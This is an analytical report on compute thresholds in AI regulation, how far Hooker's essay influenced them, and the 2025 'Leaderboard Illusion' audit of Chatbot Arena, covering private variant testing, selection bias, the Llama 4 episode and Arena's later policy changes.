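These counts can include models the EU wouldn't regulate, such as one available only in China, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. Even so, an increase from 30 models to 165 in under four years would strain a regulator with a fixed staff. That supports Hooker's objection to fixed cut-offs, though she worried mainly about small models escaping regulation, rather than a growing number of large models above the threshold.

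A threshold set relative to the largest training run covers a steadier number of models. If regulators covered every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, the median forecast would be 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of roughly 6 to 35. Some of that steadiness comes from the forecast's assumption that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models in much the same way. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

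This threshold would move with the field, as Hooker's dynamic threshold would, but unlike hers it would let developers work out in advance whether a model was covered. They would need to know the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. Compute would still be the only measure of risk, and the threshold could rise quickly. Kumar and Manning put the largest run of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have set the threshold at a tenth of that, 3.8 × 10^24, stricter than the EU's. Once the largest run passes 10^26, the relative threshold is less strict than the EU's. They point out that the choice between a relative and a fixed threshold depends partly on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from how close it is to the frontier.

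### Evidence of Hooker's influence

People who advise lawmakers have read Hooker's essay, but there is no proof that any lawmaker changed a text because of it. The strongest evidence comes from the California working group, which cites the essay twice, once to support the claim that training compute is a limited proxy for risk and once to support using compute as a first filter. Both times the group also cites other works, including Heim and Koessler's defense of thresholds for the second point. The group evidently knew her essay but could have reached the same conclusions without it.

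The California Report on Frontier AI Policy criticizes compute-only thresholds more strongly in its final version, from June 2025, than in its March draft. The final version also adds mentions of distillation and algorithmic efficiency. This is the closest case of a policy text moving toward Hooker's position. The report attributes the revisions to further review, feedback and the pace of change in the field. The working group received more than 60 submissions and doesn't name who sent them. Some commenters called compute thresholds necessary, while others wanted a stronger dismissal. The Institute for Law & AI, which published its comments, defended thresholds in general but warned that those based on training compute may become obsolete. So the request for stronger criticism may not have come from Hooker, or even from an opponent of thresholds.

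Newsom's veto is weaker evidence. He made her point about small models 12 weeks after the essay came out, but he named no researcher. Transformer's article describes him as following the lead of "certain academics" and doesn't name them either. Cohere's primer cites the essay throughout, but it shows only what her employer wanted officials to read. Fortune and The Varsity quoted her on the returns to scale but did not connect her to any bill.

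Newsom could instead have found a similar argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from about April 2024, by Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. Ball argued that banks generally want to grow even if the law treats large banks more strictly, whereas AI companies already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. One of his examples was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

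Ball saw problems whether or not regulators raised the threshold. If they kept raising it, it would cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reached the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry. He would still have allowed reporting requirements for the largest training runs, which is roughly what the 2023 order imposed. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter also argued in 2024 that the EU's threshold encourages developers to get below it without making their models less dangerous.

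Hooker's influence is easier to see among researchers, including some who want to keep thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos call her criticism reasonable and quote her on the improvements that training compute doesn't measure. To close the gaps, they propose that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They also propose that American and European regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model is built from an earlier one.

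## The 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena and the dispute over it

On 30 April 2025 Hooker announced *The Leaderboard Illusion* in a 13-post thread on X. She set out the paper's charge that Chatbot Arena favored a few large companies and praised the people who run the site. She said the project began with Aya Expanse's low share of battles, the site's name for its two-model contests. She said the study covered 2.8 million battles, 238 models and 43 companies, whereas the revised paper by Singh and colleagues gives 2 million, 243 and 42. The Decoder noticed the difference in the number of battles, since Hooker had also used the larger figure on LinkedIn. The main findings rest on smaller parts of the data, so they depend little on which total is right.

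According to the paper, the project began after its authors asked the organizers about Aya Expanse in November 2024 and learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once. That December, LMArena, the group behind the site, published a policy promising consistent sampling. The authors say they kept seeing unequal sampling and unfamiliar aliases, so they started collecting data.

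### How votes become a score

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win 75 percent of their battles. The software looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes, and it can compare two models that never met through opponents they share. The Arena score puts strength on a logarithmic scale:

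Arena score = 1000 + 400 × log10(π)

On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52 percent.

Every score is partly luck. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. A company that submits one model is as likely to get a score that is too low as one that is too high. But if it submits ten and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if all ten models are identical, because the company will tend to pick one that got lucky. Statisticians call this selection bias. Choosing among results afterwards breaks the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that they are representative.

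### Meta's 27 variants

LMArena left private battles out of the data it released, so Singh and colleagues looked for private models with a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 64 private models to 10 organizations and could not attribute another 14. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. They found none from academic labs.

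A chatbot's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Several of LMArena's own test systems said they were ChatGPT, and the paper had to reassign them by name. Still, 20 of Meta's 27 main-leaderboard variants identified themselves as Meta's at least eight times. The other seven, all with "unicorn-engine" in their aliases, did so between one and four times. The count for Meta could be a little off, but the company clearly tested far more variants than most. The paper's dating is less careful, since it puts all 27 in March although its own table lists one of them, "frost", in battles on 17 February.

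In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied any favoritism. It wrote that large labs submit more models because they build more, and that any developer could test as many as capacity allowed. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere ran its private tests for the study and had run none before.

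LMArena also rejected the charge of an unstated policy, because on 1 March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants. The old rules evidently didn't spell this out, so a small developer could have read them without learning that its rivals were choosing among dozens of candidates. Private testing was also common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models.

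### How much choosing the best is worth

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that accepts images, without telling LMArena they were the same. They also submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release.

| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Other models in between |
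|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different versions, 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap, and complained that "The Leaderboard Illusion" had left the intervals out. The revised version includes them. LMArena is right about the noise, but the paper's argument still holds, since a company could publish the 1069 score and look better without having improved its model. Chatbot Arena's official ranks take overlapping intervals into account, which limits how much a 17-point gap can improve a model's rank. The 38-point gap in the second pair is about twice its standard error, so those two versions probably do differ. One pair of each kind can show that the strategy works, but not how much companies usually gain from it.

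The margins in the table imply noise of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 10 identical models would in theory score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The paper's formula gives an upper limit of 17.7 points for 50 models with 3,000 votes each; the exact average is about 14. The two sides are therefore only a few points apart on identical models, and they agree that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

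The two sides disagree about variants whose true scores differ. "The Leaderboard Illusion" answers LMArena in an appendix to its revised version, which assumes that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants gains about 56 points and argues that most of this gain would remain however many people voted. The exact average gain, with 3,000 votes per variant, is about 47 points, of which about 43 come from picking a model that voters do prefer and only 4 from luck.

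"The Leaderboard Illusion" calls the whole gain from testing several candidates and releasing the best one a bias. LMArena says that any sizable boost has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best one. LMArena has the stronger argument here, because once fresh votes arrive, the score is a nearly correct estimate of how often voters will choose the released model. But the paper also compares a company that can try 50 candidates on real voters with one that has to guess which of its candidates voters will like. The second company may have the better set of models and still rank lower, as happens in one of the paper's simulations. This objection holds even if every published score is accurate.

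The paper's weakest number is its headline estimate of the gain from testing multiple variants. LMArena objected to a claim of 100 points or more, which came from a simulation that used an assumed spread of scores between variants. The revised text gives two inconsistent figures. A summary of findings still says that 10 variants yield about 100 points, while the main text and the appendix say that 20 variants yield about 50. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, compared with about 27 for the other figure. The smaller estimate is more plausible, though it also depends on an assumption. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues show the simulation without giving any figure in points.

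### Llama 4

Meta did this much testing before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In their abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta but describe a provider that tested 27 private variants and then published one that ranked second. That entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battle results and added the version that people could download.

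Voters may well have preferred the experimental Maverick, and its score may have been accurate, but readers of the leaderboard could reasonably have taken it for the score of the model Meta had released. The Bradley–Terry calculation would not have revealed that the two models were different. The episode also weakens LMArena's argument that a higher score means a better model, because Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters.

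### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives the developers a sample of what Arena users ask. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while a company whose model is hosted elsewhere could request only 20 percent of the data from its battles. Private variants bring in more prompts. When the authors went from one variant to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

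Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4 percent of the data went to companies with proprietary models, including 20.4 percent to OpenAI and 19.2 percent to Google. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7 percent, and fully open-source models received 8.9 percent. LMArena said the paper's figure for open models was far too low and the correct share was 40.9 percent. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6 percent, so the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. LMArena objected to counting only the fully open-source models as open.

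Some of the imbalance comes from how often the site shows each model. On their busiest days in the sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34 percent of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 3.3 percent. These are rough estimates from 100 to 150 battles a day. Each is also the highest of many daily figures, so it has the same upward bias that the authors criticize in Arena scores, though chance alone can't account for a tenfold gap. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

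To test how useful Arena data is for training, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the Arena's organizers had published, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
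|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The abstract describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result isn't reliable evidence about the live site. The paper notes a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold once developers train on data that resembles the test, as Goodhart's law describes. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that training on Arena data greatly improves a model's scores from an AI judge on prompts like the Arena's.

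The MMLU result is weaker evidence of overfitting than "The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests, because a model could become much better at conversation without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. Showing that the benefit was specific to the Arena would have required a second test of open-ended answers, with prompts from another source.

Their study of the prompts is more convincing. About 7 percent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so a company with a large sample of last month's prompts has a real advantage.

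### Models that disappeared

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by the spring of 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones, a modest difference. Old models have to make room for new ones, but a retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked when it was active. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but left early would have missed the benefit. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through while the tasks changed was enough to change the ranking. The simulation used win rates chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how many real rankings are wrong.

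### The recommendations and what LMArena did

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena, since renamed Arena, adopted one in full and parts of others. Its current rules appear in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, and the slightly later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
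| Publish every private score permanently | Mark some scores "provisional" | Results go privately to the developer, who can withdraw the model |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Everyone may test several, subject to capacity | The same, with no stated cap |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No commitment | No quota |
| Show models in whatever pairs reduce uncertainty fastest | Defended showing the best models more often | "Typically uniform" for public models, with adjustments |
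| List every removed model | Promised to mark retired models | Public list |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* treats its first recommendation as the most urgent, but Arena has not accepted it and uses a label instead. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model that was tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes after release. This policy is broader than LMArena's original promise, which applied only when more than 10 variants were tested in parallel. It is also vaguer, because LMArena had promised to wait for 2,000 new votes and the policy requires only "enough".

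Lucky early votes keep inflating a model's score as new votes come in, though by less, unless Arena discards them. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models with 1,000 votes each, the policy's minimum, and picks the highest scorer, whose score starts about 22 points too high. After 2,000 more votes, its combined score would still be about 7 points too high. Arena can choose to discard early votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated several scores for Claude Fable 5 from votes cast since the start of that month.

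Arena has done more about uneven sampling. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to common kinds of battle, so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often the site shows it. Arena says in its policy that this keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets. The weighting may remove the bias from sampling, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing only its best result or change who receives the prompts. It also widens the confidence intervals, which makes lucky scores a little more likely.

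The rules for early releases now address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score at launch, before its model is available elsewhere, has to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

LMArena's record on openness is mixed. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. In the 2026 versions, it promises only a fraction of the data, though it still says anyone can use that fraction to audit the ranking. None of these versions requires Arena to disclose how many private variants a company tested before a release, and outsiders can't estimate the selection bias in a score without that number.

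### Outside opinion and later evidence

Most early commentators agreed with the audit. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, wrote that Chatbot Arena was one of the two language-model leaderboards he respected most and that he was discouraged to see large vendors gaming it. He thought complex benchmarks like these predict real usefulness better than multiple-choice tests but are probably easier to game. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* went further, saying companies frequently manipulate the ranking. This overstates what the paper found on private testing, since the companies were using a service the organizers offered. None of these writers had tested the Arena themselves, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

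According to The Logic, LMArena publicly argued that pre-release tests show developers which variant the community likes best and that this "doesn’t mean the leaderboard is biased". A month before the audit, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluators, had already identified the problem with this defense. Models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site, in which case the community's favorite is the model best fitted to that community.

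Later evidence about the Arena's reliability comes largely from Arena itself and mostly concerns the votes. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter for repeated prompts, which discards about 10 percent of votes, and another for prompts that try to expose a model's identity. Two months later it began removing people whose votes looked arbitrary. In May 2026 it reported two biases in a new kind of battle that begins midway through an ordinary chat. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added corrections for both to the Bradley–Terry calculation. It can correct biases like these because it holds all the votes, whereas companies make their selections before a score is public.

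Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses evidence from real working sessions, such as whether people download the files or complain. One of its measures, steerability, originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena changed the formula in September, after noticing that the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for being right the first time.
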